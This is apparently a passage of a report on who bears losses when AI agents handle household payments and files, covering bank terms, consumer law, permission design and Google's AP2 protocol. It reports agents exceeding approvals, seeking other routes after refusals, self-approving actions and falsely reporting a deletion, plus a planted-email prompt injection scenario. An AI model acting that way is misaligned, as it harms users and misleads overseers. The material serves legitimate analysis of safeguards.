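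The evidence for agents acting on their own is weak. It comes from unnamed people at the banks, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. A bank might also think Maya's assistant had gone rogue when it had only misread a reminder, or might notice nothing. The banks still have reason for some caution, because version B requires only an ordinary assistant and a planted email.

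Banks also have a financial reason to keep agents away from deposits. Albu cites a report in which the chief economist of Apollo, an investment company, warned that assistants could automatically move idle cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. The average American checking account pays 0.1%. On a balance of $10,000, a customer who let an agent do this would earn $330 to $500 a year instead of $10.

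JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half their combined annual earnings. Banks also use these deposits to fund loans, so the economist thought widespread use of such agents could affect the wider financial system.

A read-only rule both prevents fraud and keeps deposits where they are, so it is hard to tell how much each reason counted. Bank of America's wish for human approval fits the security reason better, because a customer could still approve a transfer to an account with a higher rate. A permanent ban on outside agents, combined with a bank's own agent that never suggests moving money elsewhere, would look more like an attempt to protect deposits.

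### November 2026: customers answer for their agents

A bank can't reliably block agents it can't recognise, so several banks have said they will not reverse transactions started by automated assistants, whether or not these were mistakes. According to a TechCrunch report of 18 November, summarised in *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), Citi had updated its online agreement that week, PNC changed its terms that day, and Citizens emailed its customers a similar warning. JPMorgan and Bank of America had announced similar policies in October.

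Citi's new terms reportedly go furthest on security, by making customers responsible for what hackers do if an outside tool leaks their login details or is hacked. Customers who use Citi's own agents do not take on this extra liability. Citi said it wanted customers "to understand the risks associated with sharing banking credentials". That explains why the bank treats an outside tool with a shared password differently from its own, but not why a customer should bear the whole loss when a fraudster exploits a weakness she had no way of finding.

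PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) likewise reports that the updated agreement makes customers responsible for agents acting on their behalf. Collins's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (2026) presents the change as leaving customers on their own.

The change is smaller than the coverage suggests. An older version of Citi's *Terms & Conditions*, which gives America Online as an example of an internet service, already treats any access with a valid user ID and password as authorised. The bank would carry out an instruction "regardless of the identity of the individual who is actually accessing the system". Customers also promised not to let anyone else use their login. A customer who gave her password to an assistant therefore already breached that agreement, or came close to it, depending on whether the assistant's provider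 counted as a "person".

Wells Fargo followed on 24 November. Its summary for customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (Wells Fargo, 2026), states that requests from an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The agreement itself is firmer. Under the new section 15, quoted in *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026), the bank treats an agent's instructions as "initiated and authorized directly by you" and does not have to check them any further. The section also states, in capital letters, that customers use any AI agent at their own risk, and it makes them solely responsible for monitoring their agents. A customer who read only the summary could reasonably think that the bank would look at each case.

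Anyone who kept using online banking after that date agreed to the change without having to click anything. The section covers about 70 million digital customers, according to Faisal.

Wells Fargo already had a similar rule for people. The May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) lets a customer appoint a "delegate", such as a relative or bookkeeper, to use her accounts. Every transaction the delegate makes counts as authorised by the customer, "including those you did not want or intend", unless she has told the bank that the delegate's authority has ended and the bank has had time to act.

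But Wells Fargo gives human delegates their own usernames and lets customers restrict many of them to particular tasks or to viewing the account. The November summary mentions no such tools for outside agents, which typically log in with the customer's password. Maya would be as responsible for an assistant as for a bookkeeper, but she would have fewer ways to limit what the assistant does. The rule would be easier to defend if Wells Fargo let her create a view-only login for the assistant, or one with a $2,000 limit.

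According to the summary, customers are also responsible for what other people do in their accounts through Wells Fargo's own AI tools, if the customer gave those people access. So not every bank exempts its own agents as Citi does. Colliander (2026) points out in *Bankerna* that several of the largest banks tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants. If other banks copied Citi, customers might choose their bank's assistant because of who pays for mistakes, even if an outside assistant made fewer.

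Robinhood, an online broker, lets AI agents place orders but limits how much they can lose. According to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, it keeps an agent's money in a separate account, enforces the spending limits that customers set, and provides a button that shuts the agent off. Its terms still leave the user with "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent". But if Maya's assistant could reach only a separate account holding $500, version B would cost her at most $500 instead of $1,900.

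### What regulators have done so far

Regulators at first seemed to side with the banks. According to Albu, they privately welcomed the restrictions on agents in October, although officials thought the law might need to be clearer about how a customer authorises an autonomous system and who is liable when something goes wrong. Wall Street executives had contacted the Federal Reserve about the rapid growth of agents. The Fed declined to comment.

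The November terms drew a less favorable response. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December that regulators were examining the banks' liability policies for agents. On 8 December, PYMNTS reported that California was examining the banks' terms. The two reports may concern the same inquiry.

It is consistent to welcome the restrictions and still question the terms. Keeping an agent out prevents the loss, though it makes banking somewhat less convenient. If the bank fails to keep the agent out and then makes the customer bear the loss, the bank has less reason to improve its checks. Banks could reply that customers who bear the loss will stop sharing their passwords. Some probably will, but many won't hear about the new terms until they ask for a refund.

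### Version B under each agreement

The table shows who would bear the losses in version B if each agreement applied as written, assuming Maya pays $20 a month for the assistant. Federal payment law may still entitle her to a refund from the bank, because she cannot waive that right by contract.

| Agreement | The $1,900 | The sister's medical papers |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT consumer terms | Maya, who could recover at most $240 from OpenAI | No limit on the sister's own claim |
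| Claude consumer terms | Maya, who could recover at most $120 from Anthropic | No limit on the sister's own claim, but Anthropic could ask Maya to cover it |
| Wells Fargo's agreement since 24 November | Maya, because the assistant's order counts as hers | Not covered |
| Citi's agreement since November, as reported | Maya, even if someone hacked the assistant | Not covered |
| OpenAI's business agreement, if an accountant runs the assistant | Mostly the accountant, as between the firm and OpenAI | No limit on the sister's own claim |

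Citi's reported wording about hacking may not fit version B exactly, because the fraudster sent an email rather than breaking into the assistant. That would do little to help Maya, since the terms also make her responsible for ordinary activity through the tool.

The accountant's case is different because Maya has not accepted OpenAI's business agreement. That agreement can limit what the firm recovers from OpenAI, but not what the firm owes Maya. Her own agreement with the firm might include a term meant to limit what it owes her.

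If Maya runs the assistant herself, the provider can tell her that the bank should have stopped a suspicious payment, and the bank can tell her that the assistant was not its product. When an assistant signs in with a customer's password, the two companies may have no contract with each other, so neither has agreed to share the loss.

OpenAI's terms also require her to check output before relying on it, and Wells Fargo's make her solely responsible for monitoring the agent. To do both properly, she would have to check every action, which in the earlier example cost a user far more than it saved.

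## Why terms of service fall short as a safeguard

Both companies can reply that Maya agreed to these terms, and standard terms do have their uses. A careful customer can learn from them what a service is for and what she risks by using it. A provider can use them to forbid fraud and harassment and to close the accounts of people who break the rules. If the terms cap how much a company can lose on each customer, the company can also plan, and may charge less.

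The effect on price is probably small for a household assistant. On the invented figures used earlier, a provider that checked new payees and paid for every remaining loss would spend $3 per user a year, out of the $240 that a $20 monthly subscription brings in.

Terms of service can give developers the legal certainty they want while leaving users unprotected. *Liability Considerations for Agent Developers in Crypto* (2025), a guide from the investment firm Variant, warns that a developer without binding terms has to rely on judge-made law, which has hardly dealt with AI agents. It cites *Singh v. Illusory Systems* as an example of terms that worked. After the Nomad Bridge, a cryptocurrency service, lost $186 million in a hack, a man named Singh sued its developer for negligence. The court dismissed the claim because the terms said he used the service at his sole risk and could not recover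 for hacks by third parties.

Terms of service work best between businesses that can negotiate them. According to Barry's *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print*, a business customer could ask an AI supplier for a warranty of accuracy for its particular use, partial compensation for serious errors, and disclosure of known problems. Large financial institutions have the buying power to demand all three, though most don't use it. However, a small merchant that depends on Amazon probably can't negotiate Amazon's terms and may be unable to leave, according to the American law firm FBT Gibbons.

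### Almost nobody reads them

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 people to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. Its terms would have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read at normal speed, but participants spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93% agreed. The terms allowed NameDrop to share users' data with their employers and the National Security Agency, and required users to give up their first-born child as payment. Ninety-eight percent of participants missed these clauses.

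A later experiment by the same researchers tested 500 people aged 50 or over. Most of them accepted terms that entitled the network to one of their organs, according to Public Citizen's *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service*.

Shoppers on real websites read the terms no more carefully than people joining a made-up one. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. People might read more carefully when they are about to connect a bank account.

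The traditional defence of terms of service is that a few careful readers protect everyone, because a seller in a competitive market has to improve its terms if those readers refuse to buy. Bakos and colleagues tested this idea, which economists call the informed-minority hypothesis. If one or two in 1,000 of the companies' visitors had opened a licence, each company would have had about one reader, which is probably too few to make it rewrite its terms.

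Software could now read the terms for users. In *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?*, Hoffman expects AI to make it much cheaper for consumers to understand and contest contracts, but he also expects companies to respond with vaguer grounds for refusing claims and stricter deadlines and paperwork. An assistant that explains its own provider's terms also has a conflict of interest.

Carelessness only partly explains why customers don't read terms of service. In a ProMarket article, Obar partly blames the design of "I agree" buttons, which help people skip the documents. Boyack writes in *Modern Consumer Contracting and Online Terms* that making digital terms longer costs a company nothing. A safeguard that depends on customers reading the terms won't protect many of them, whoever is to blame.

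### What a careful reader still would not know

Suppose Maya reads every word. She learns that she is responsible for what the assistant does, but not what it will do.

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 300 computer tasks with harmless instructions. The danger came from what the agents found or did while carrying them out. An agent might, for example, forward a document to an outsider without noticing that it contained passwords. Claude 4.5 Opus, the safest model tested on its own, did something harmful in at least one of three attempts on 48% of the tasks. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the figure was 73%. These models date from late 2025, and the researchers designed the tasks to trigger mistakes, so the percentages are a poor guide to Maya's chance of a loss on an ordinary day. But she could give a sensible instruction and have no reason to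 expect trouble.

Since providers can change the service without notice, she might also consent to one model and have another paying her bills a month later.

People do accept risks they can't predict, as a patient does in agreeing to an operation. But the surgeon first explains the main risks and roughly how often they occur, and the patient's consent doesn't excuse a careless operation. Maya's agreement would mean more if the provider told her how often its assistant pays the wrong person, or if she could lose only a fixed sum. As things stand, her consent is weak evidence that she accepted any loss except the one in version D.

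### A clause about losses does not stop one

An "as is" clause does nothing to delay the payment when the planted email reaches Maya's mailbox. It matters only after the money is gone and she asks for it back.

Liability law in general also acts after the event, and relies on people taking care beforehand to avoid paying. A term that leaves the loss with Maya could work the same way, by giving her a reason to keep approvals on, but only if she knows about it.

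Terms of service can prevent some harm directly, because a provider can suspend a user who breaks them. They are useless against the fraudster in version B, who never signed up for Maya's assistant and only sent her an email.

So it is not much of an objection that terms act after the event. It matters more which party they leave with the loss.

### The loss moves away from the party that could prevent it

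A low cap on damages can make a worthwhile precaution unprofitable. In the earlier example, a check on new payees cost the provider $1 per user a year and prevented $8 of expected losses. If the terms cap each claim at $240 and the yearly chance of a loss is 0.2%, the provider expects to pay 0.002 × $240 = $0.48 per user. The check removes 80% of that, saving the provider about $0.38, so a provider that considers only its liability won't spend $1 on it.

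In *Contract and Commercial Law Challenges with AI Products and Services*, computer scientist Fortnow and law professor Kim explain why AI companies have a weaker case for disclaiming liability than ordinary software companies do. Google disclaims liability for errors in its spreadsheet program, but the program rarely makes errors and contains only what users put into it. ChatGPT produces its own content, so it can cause harm that the user did nothing to start. Fortnow and Kim were writing about chatbots, but their point applies even more to software that chooses whom to pay.

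Developers can fairly reply that they don't know which accounts a user will connect, and that one fault repeated across thousands of users could bankrupt a small company. Those are good reasons to have some cap on liability, but poor reasons to set it at a few months' fees. In the example, any cap above $625 would make the check worth its cost to the provider, since 0.002 × 80% × $625 = $1.

The terms sometimes leave the loss with the right person, as with the photographs, which Maya could most easily have saved. But in versions A and C, they leave most or all of the loss with her, although the provider could have prevented it with little effort.

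### Maya's sister agreed to nothing

A contract generally can't take rights away from someone who is not a party to it, so a cap on damages or an arbitration clause in the terms of service doesn't affect the sister's claim over her medical papers.

An indemnity from Maya is of limited use to the provider, because few households could pay a large award.

As agents start to hire other agents, more people will be affected, like the sister, by an agent whose terms they never agreed to. Variant describes a user who asks a personal agent to trade cryptocurrency. The agent passes the money to a second company's trading agent, which misreads some code and sends the money where nobody can recover it. The user may never have agreed to the second company's terms, so those terms may not protect the company from a negligence claim. Variant advises developers to get users' agreement wherever they can,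 but no company can get agreement from everyone its agent might affect.

### Documents that do not fit together

Even one company's terms can be hard to reconcile. Fortnow and Kim describe the three sets of terms that governed Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, in 2023. One excluded Amazon's liability for damages of any kind, as far as the law allowed. Another capped its liability at $50 or the price of the device, whichever was more.

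Maya's assistant may involve a model developer, an agent provider, a wallet, a bank and a shop, each with its own terms. FBT Gibbons warns that a platform's terms may be written on the assumption that an agent can do something that a shop's checkout terms restrict, so Maya could follow her provider's rules and still break the shop's. The firm expects early disputes to depend on which terms apply. Pattison and Boulos (2026) complain in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that shops and other platforms can use their terms to block agents that users have expressly authorised.

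Terms that don't conflict can also leave the user with the loss. If the provider, the wallet and the bank each make Maya responsible for the same payment, none of them has agreed to reimburse her.

Contracts can work differently, as when card networks use them to bind thousands of banks and shops to the same rules on refunds. This is possible because one organisation writes the rules for everyone, and no such organisation yet exists for AI agents.

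### Terms that courts will not enforce

American courts first ask whether the customer accepted the terms. According to National Law Review's *From Click to Contract* (2026), recent appeals court decisions enforce online terms, even unread ones, if users had reasonably conspicuous notice of them and did something that clearly showed agreement.

A court can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term. Most states require some unfairness in how the parties made the contract, such as small print or a lack of choice, and some in what the term does. Terms of service nearly always involve the first kind of unfairness, but courts don't strike out a term just because it is harsh. An arbitration clause can also prevent a judge from hearing Maya's objection, or leave her to pursue a $1,900 claim alone. In 2011 the US Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode a California rule protecting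 consumers' right to bring class actions.

Federal payment law is more useful to her, because it voids any waiver of its refund rights. Fortnow and Kim explain that a seller also can't disclaim an express warranty, such as a factual promise in an advertisement. But warranty rules were written for goods, and a court may decide that an AI assistant is a service.

Maya would have an easier test to meet in Europe. Under the European Union's *Council Directive 93/13/EEC* (1993), a term that the parties did not individually negotiate is unfair if, "contrary to the requirement of good faith", it creates a significant imbalance in their rights and duties to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract still applies if it can work without that term. The directive lists terms that may be unfair, and several resemble those in the agreements for AI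 services and American bank accounts.

| Clause | Matching item on the directive's list |
|---|---|
| Damages capped at a few months' fees | Inappropriately limiting the consumer's rights when the supplier performs badly |
| The service may change without notice | Changing the service without a valid reason |
| Any order made with the customer's login counts as hers | Making the consumer prove what the law requires the other party to prove |
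| Disputes go to private arbitration | Hindering the consumer's right to take legal action |

A term that matches the list is not automatically unfair, because the list is only indicative and a court looks at all the circumstances. Pandit and colleagues conclude that the terms they studied are potentially unfair and that consumer authorities should investigate. Their clearest example is DeepSeek's statement that only Chinese law applies. EU consumers keep the directive's protection despite a choice of foreign law if the contract has a close connection with the EU.

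Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice strengthen the directive. National courts have to consider whether a term is unfair even if the consumer doesn't raise the point. They also generally can't replace an unfair term with a milder one, so a court that found a €240 cap unfair would have to remove it. A company therefore has a reason to choose a moderate cap. In some cross-border cases, it also risks a fine, and the maximum must be at least 4% of its yearly turnover in the countries concerned.

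Section 62 of Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 uses the same test of good faith and imbalance. The Act also covers notices, so an unfair notice on the provider's website could not limit what the provider owes Maya's sister. Taylor Wessing (2015), a law firm, adds that a term with two possible meanings is read in the way that is better for the consumer, and that no business can exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

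If a court strikes out a term, Maya regains the claims she would have had without it, but she doesn't necessarily get her money, because a negligence claim for lost money may still fail. She also has to contest the term. A clause that no court would uphold can still save a company a lot of money if customers believe it and don't challenge it. Hoffman cites figures from American health insurance, where fewer than 1% of people with refused claims under one large scheme appealed in 2023, although most of those who appealed won.

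### When the agent clicks "I agree"

Maya had the chance to read her provider's terms, but when the assistant orders a $90 kettle, it may accept a shop's terms that she never sees. The American test of conspicuous notice is then hard to apply, because the notice may have been clear on a page that only the software opened. English law has a similar difficulty because, as the British law firm Cripps explains, a customer doesn't need to have read the terms, but the seller must have given her a fair chance to see them.

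According to *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* (Rida, 2025), the usual European view resembles the American law of agency, in that a contract that an AI agent accepts binds the user only within the authority she gave or appeared to give. Online sellers must also let customers review and correct an order.

That approach suggests a sensible division between ordinary terms and unusual ones. Someone who sends a housekeeper to buy a kettle can expect to be bound by the shop's ordinary terms on delivery and returns, but she has not authorised the housekeeper to give up her right to go to court. English courts already expect a business to draw more attention to a term the more unusual or burdensome it is, and they could apply the same rule when an AI agent clicks to accept. The sale would still stand, but Maya would not be bound by a surprising clause just because her assistant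 had accepted it.

In theory, an agent could handle terms of service better than a person, because it can read 20 pages in seconds and warn its user about the arbitration clause. But agents did badly when Ding and colleagues showed them misleading pop-ups in 50 tasks. A task counted as a failure if the agent clicked the option that trusted the pop-up in any of three attempts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed in 94% of these tasks and Claude 4.5 Opus in 44%. In other tasks, both models ran installation scripts without opening them, because they trusted the instructions in an accompanying file. Newer models may be more careful, but a shop's "I agree" button looks far less suspicious than a fake pop-up.

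Businesses can reduce the uncertainty by requiring a person to take part. Variant suggests that an agent's developer have the agent send each new user a link to its terms and ask her to agree to them. The law firm Sheppard Mullin, quoted by PYMNTS, suggests that shops use a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from software, to confirm that a human is present. Both steps make it more likely that the terms bind Maya, but not that she will read them.

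### Private law-making

In *Adhesive Terms and Liability for AI Agents*, Nancy Kim argues that companies use standard terms to enact "private laws", which she sees as a larger problem than unread contracts. Courts and legislatures have not yet decided who pays for the harm agents cause, so for now the companies that sell agents will mostly decide this themselves.

Companies have used their terms this way before. When it was unclear whether companies could lawfully track people online, Facebook and Google made users agree to tracking as a condition of using their services, then cited that agreement when they were sued. Fortnow and Kim call this "the contracts trap". In a separate article on copyright, *AI and the Fine Print Disruption of Copyright*, Kim adds that scale makes the difference, because a company can use terms to change the legal rights of a huge number of people at once. Wells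 Fargo, for example, added its new section on AI agents without anyone voting on it.

Customers have to live with a bank's terms of service much as they would with a law, until a court or legislature overrides them. The terms don't bind outsiders, and a customer can leave a bank more easily than a country. But leaving is less useful when several of the largest banks adopt similar rules in the same month.

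Kim proposes a test with three steps:

1. Sort the terms into those that assert the company's own property rights and those that take away rights the user already has.
2. Identify what harm occurred and what caused it.
3. If the harm is to the user, apply only the terms that assert property rights. If it is to a third party, hold the company strictly liable, meaning liable even if it was careful.

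Under this test, the cap on damages would disappear in versions A to C, because the cap takes away rights Maya would otherwise have. She would still need a valid claim against the provider. Her sister would be in a much stronger position, since she would not have to prove that anyone was careless. Companies could keep their codes of conduct, so a provider could still ban a user who sent spam.

The rule for third parties is more debatable. It seems fair when an agent leaks a stranger's medical papers by itself, but it is harder to justify when a user deliberately uses the agent against someone and the company had taken every reasonable precaution. Much would then depend on whether a court, in applying the second step, treated the user or the agent as the cause.

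Fortnow and Kim go further and say that, until AI has its own regulations, courts should treat only the licensing and use provisions in terms for AI products as contracts. Maya could then be unable to enforce promises the provider made her in the same document. The British rule is better on this point because an unfair term doesn't bind the consumer, but she can still rely on it if she wants to.

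### What better drafting could change

There is evidence that shorter and clearer terms would help little. Marotta-Wurgler's *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* followed software shoppers online and found that displaying a licence more prominently had little effect on how many people read it. Those who read it were just as likely to buy the product when the licence was one-sided.

Even if a provider got every customer to read a single clear page of terms, Maya still couldn't predict what her assistant would do, and the page wouldn't bind her sister. Plain wording might even help the provider, because under the EU directive courts don't review a plainly worded term that defines the main subject of the contract.

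Changing what the terms promise would do more than rewording them. A provider could promise to refund any payment above the user's limit, so that it would bear the $4,800 in version C, as it should. It could also raise its liability cap enough to make precautions worth their cost, and give notice before replacing the model. Providers, wallets and banks could agree on which of them refunds the customer first. Moderate terms like these would be more likely to survive a challenge in court.

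A provider gains little from generous terms if customers never compare them, and a competitor with worse terms can charge slightly less. A provider that wants credit for a refund promise would do better to put it in its advertisements, where people might see it.

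## Permissions, approvals and records that show who authorised what

Whatever a provider promises about refunds, Maya is better off if the assistant cannot lose much. If it still loses something, she needs to be able to show what she had allowed. Good design can help limit the loss and give her that evidence.

### Narrow credentials

A token is much safer than a password only if it grants no more access than the job needs. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes limits on resources, such as a folder or an account, from limits on tasks, such as "pay the bills". Ordinary software can enforce a resource limit exactly by checking whether the folder or account is on a list of permitted ones. Deciding whether an action is part of paying the bills takes interpretation, and a planted email can influence a model's interpretation.

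South and colleagues propose that users write limits in plain language, which an AI model would translate into a precise list of permissions. The user would check the list, and software without an AI model would enforce it. They admit that users may miss mistakes in the translation.

In version B, a token that opened only the household bills folder would have protected the medical papers even after the assistant obeyed the email, but it would not have affected the $1,900.

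Being able to cancel a permission matters as much as keeping it narrow. Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, they found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder permanently, because old sessions kept the permission. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, they could not set permissions at all. These products change quickly, and the tests came before dots and Muse. But research prototypes have a similar weakness. Only six of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

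*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called Bounded Agents, which keeps a history of the session and rejects forbidden combinations of actions. In principle, such a system could let Maya's assistant read a stranger's email or pay a new payee, but not do one straight after the other.

### Limits outside the model

A spending limit enforced by a bank, card issuer or payment tool is harder for an agent to ignore than an instruction in a chat. It is also better evidence, because the setting has a date and an amount. If a $4,800 payment goes through despite a $2,000 limit, the company that ran the check will find it hard to blame Maya's wording.

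*Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a way to stop an agent from splitting a large payment to get around a limit. Before each payment, the software reserves the amount against both a limit per payment and a running total, then issues a single-use credential. With a daily limit of $2,000, a first instalment of $1,600 would leave $400, so the software would refuse a second instalment of $1,600. Reserving the money first also prevents two simultaneous payments from using the same remaining allowance.

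The total covers only payments that pass through the same check, so an assistant with a card and a bank account may have a separate allowance for each. A daily limit would not catch version A if the two $1,500 payments were two weeks apart, and it would not catch version B because $1,900 is below the limit.

### Whether people read what they approve

The usual way to prevent losses below the limit is to ask the user for approval. This works only if users read the requests, and the evidence suggests they often don't.

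Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers using the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

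Anthropic was arguing for that reviewer, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, with none of their own projects at risk. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% is what one would expect if people stop reading. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's individual requests, though most of those are probably harmless. They reject 39% of the plans it presents, which suggests they pay more attention to a few larger decisions.

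*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study of 113 people more like Maya, none of whom worked in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet. One group had to allow or refuse every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

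| Who decided | Excess actions blocked | Requests per person | Time spent, including set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 59.6% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| A model, with referrals to the participant | 53.9% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| The participant's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The group that set rules did worst because they mostly avoided deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excess actions when the assistant asked. Only the difference between this group and the group that decided on every action remained statistically significant after correction. Some of the excess actions were harmless, such as a call to the airport, which nearly everyone approved. But even in the group that decided on every action, about a third let the assistant delete the timesheet.

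Yan's participants saw 18 short requests in plain language, while Anthropic's testers saw technical commands over longer sessions. These differences may explain much of the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%, although neither study tested whether they do.

Unclear approval requests also do damage outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request did not make clear what the command would do; some reports involved both. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests telling users whether they could undo the action. It also notes that agents look for another route after a refusal, so refusing one command may not prevent the result.

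This favours asking Maya only about new payees, payments above her limit, private files leaving the account and permanent deletion, and explaining each request well. A request about the plumber should show that the account number came from an email and that the sender is new. The software may not need to ask about actions it can reverse. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, recommend building such "rollbacks" but warn that easy reversal could make developers and users less careful.

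An approval proves that somebody with access to Maya's phone accepted a particular request, but not that she understood it, so the log should keep exactly what the screen showed. If an automated reviewer approved the action instead, the provider can't cite her consent to that action. This will matter more often, because Anthropic announced in October that automated review would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

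The log has to show whether the user or the agent approved each action. Michael and Roesner found that Claude sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an email draft, even though the user had selected "Needs approval".

### Accurate records that don't connect

A useful log records the instruction that started the task, the agent's tool requests and the services' responses. The agent's own account is not a substitute because it may be false. An agent called Ash, for example, falsely reported that it had deleted a password.

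Even good logs may not settle a dispute if they are split among several companies. In an example from Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The shop has an order from the user's account, the provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. The shop saw only a valid token, which the user might have approved weeks earlier for other purchases.

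### Google's Agent Payments Protocol, step by step

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is meant to connect these records. Google announced it in September 2025 and donated it in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards. Nawrocki (2026) reports in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that the new version added support for purchases made while the user is away.

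AP2 relies on digital signatures. The signer uses a secret key to sign a record, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether it has changed since. AP2 also uses hashes, short codes calculated from a record's contents, to show that two records concern the same purchase.

AP2 originally had an Intent Mandate for what the user wanted, a Cart Mandate for the goods and a Payment Mandate for the payment. The current version, described in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate. Each is "open" while it contains only the user's limits and "closed" once it covers a specific purchase. If Maya is away, a purchase works like this:

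1. She describes what she wants, and the agent turns her request into limits, such as the permitted shops, items and budget.
2. A screen run by ordinary code, not by an AI model, shows her the limits. She confirms with a check such as a fingerprint, which creates the signed open mandates. They name the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them, and they should expire as soon as practical.
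3. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a record of the contents and price.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that basket with its own key. Both contain the hash of the shop's record.
5. The company that supplies the payment details, such as a wallet provider, checks the Payment Mandate against Maya's limits and issues a payment token.
6. The shop checks the Checkout Mandate against her limits and its own basket. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this purchase.
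7. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

If Maya is present, she sees the final basket and approves it herself. A shop that is unsure what she wanted can also bring her back to confirm.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows the agent provider to sign with its own key instead of the user's. The signature then proves only that the provider recorded the user's approval, which is weaker evidence when the dispute is with the provider.

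### The household case with signed records

Suppose that all of Maya's payments went through AP2, even though the protocol started with cards and support for bank transfers is still planned.

In version A, Maya signs a mandate for one electricity bill. AP2 forbids the agent from presenting the mandate again unless the first attempt failed, so a second payment needs a new mandate. But the agent software that made the mistake is the same software that has to follow this rule. *Provable Authority* cites later work by Lan and colleagues that would enforce single use. If the second payment went through on the old mandate, the records would show one permission and two payments, which is good evidence against the provider. If the assistant had presented the reminder as a new bill and Maya had approved it, the records would show that she authorised both payments.

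In version B, a list of permitted shops may not be enough, because under AP2 the shop checks that list, and here the shop is the fraudster. Maya would also need a limit on payees in her Payment Mandate, so that the wallet provider could refuse the $1,900. If the assistant asked her to approve "Plumber, $1,900" and she did, every signature would be valid. The planted email would appear only in the agent's own log, not in the mandates. The mandates would not cover the medical papers either, because AP2 deals only with payments.

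In version C, the wallet provider should refuse the $4,800 payment because Maya signed a budget of $2,000. If it paid anyway, she could show that the payment broke her limit and that the provider had a duty under the protocol to check. But if she mentioned the limit in the chat, the agent left it out of the mandate and she signed without noticing, the signed record would help the provider. The provider should therefore keep her original request as well as the limits derived from it.

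None of this determines who pays. According to its documentation, AP2 is meant to give payment networks "supporting evidence" for their own liability rules, and the specification leaves handling disputes to others. Proof that the assistant exceeded Maya's limit would help her against the provider, but an American bank might still treat her as having given the assistant access. Wagman adds that a signature can't show whether the agent understood the user's preferences or acted in the user's interest.

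### The card networks

The card networks have similar schemes. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop check that it is dealing with a genuine agent. That helps against impostors, but not in a case like version A, where the assistant was genuine. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, creates a tamper-proof record of what the user authorised. It is compatible with AP2 and resembles it more closely than Visa's protocol does.

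The FIDO Alliance (2026) is using AP2 and Verifiable Intent as starting points for common standards, and says that members from Visa and Mastercard chair its payments group. Both card networks already have dispute rules that bind banks and shops, so they could attach consequences to a missing or broken mandate, which Google could not do alone.

### Tying an agent to a person

A payment record is of little use to someone who doesn't know whose agent acted. South and colleagues proposed "authenticated delegation" in January 2025, before AP2 existed, and it covers more than payments. It extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind many "Sign in with" buttons, with three linked tokens:

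- one identifies the user;
- one identifies the agent and may describe its abilities and limits;
- one, signed by the user, authorises that agent to act and says for what, until when and how to revoke the permission.

A shop or bank could check all three before accepting an order, which could change the legal result in version C. A shop that has received Maya's signed $2,000 limit can't easily claim it believed the assistant was allowed to buy a $4,800 boiler.

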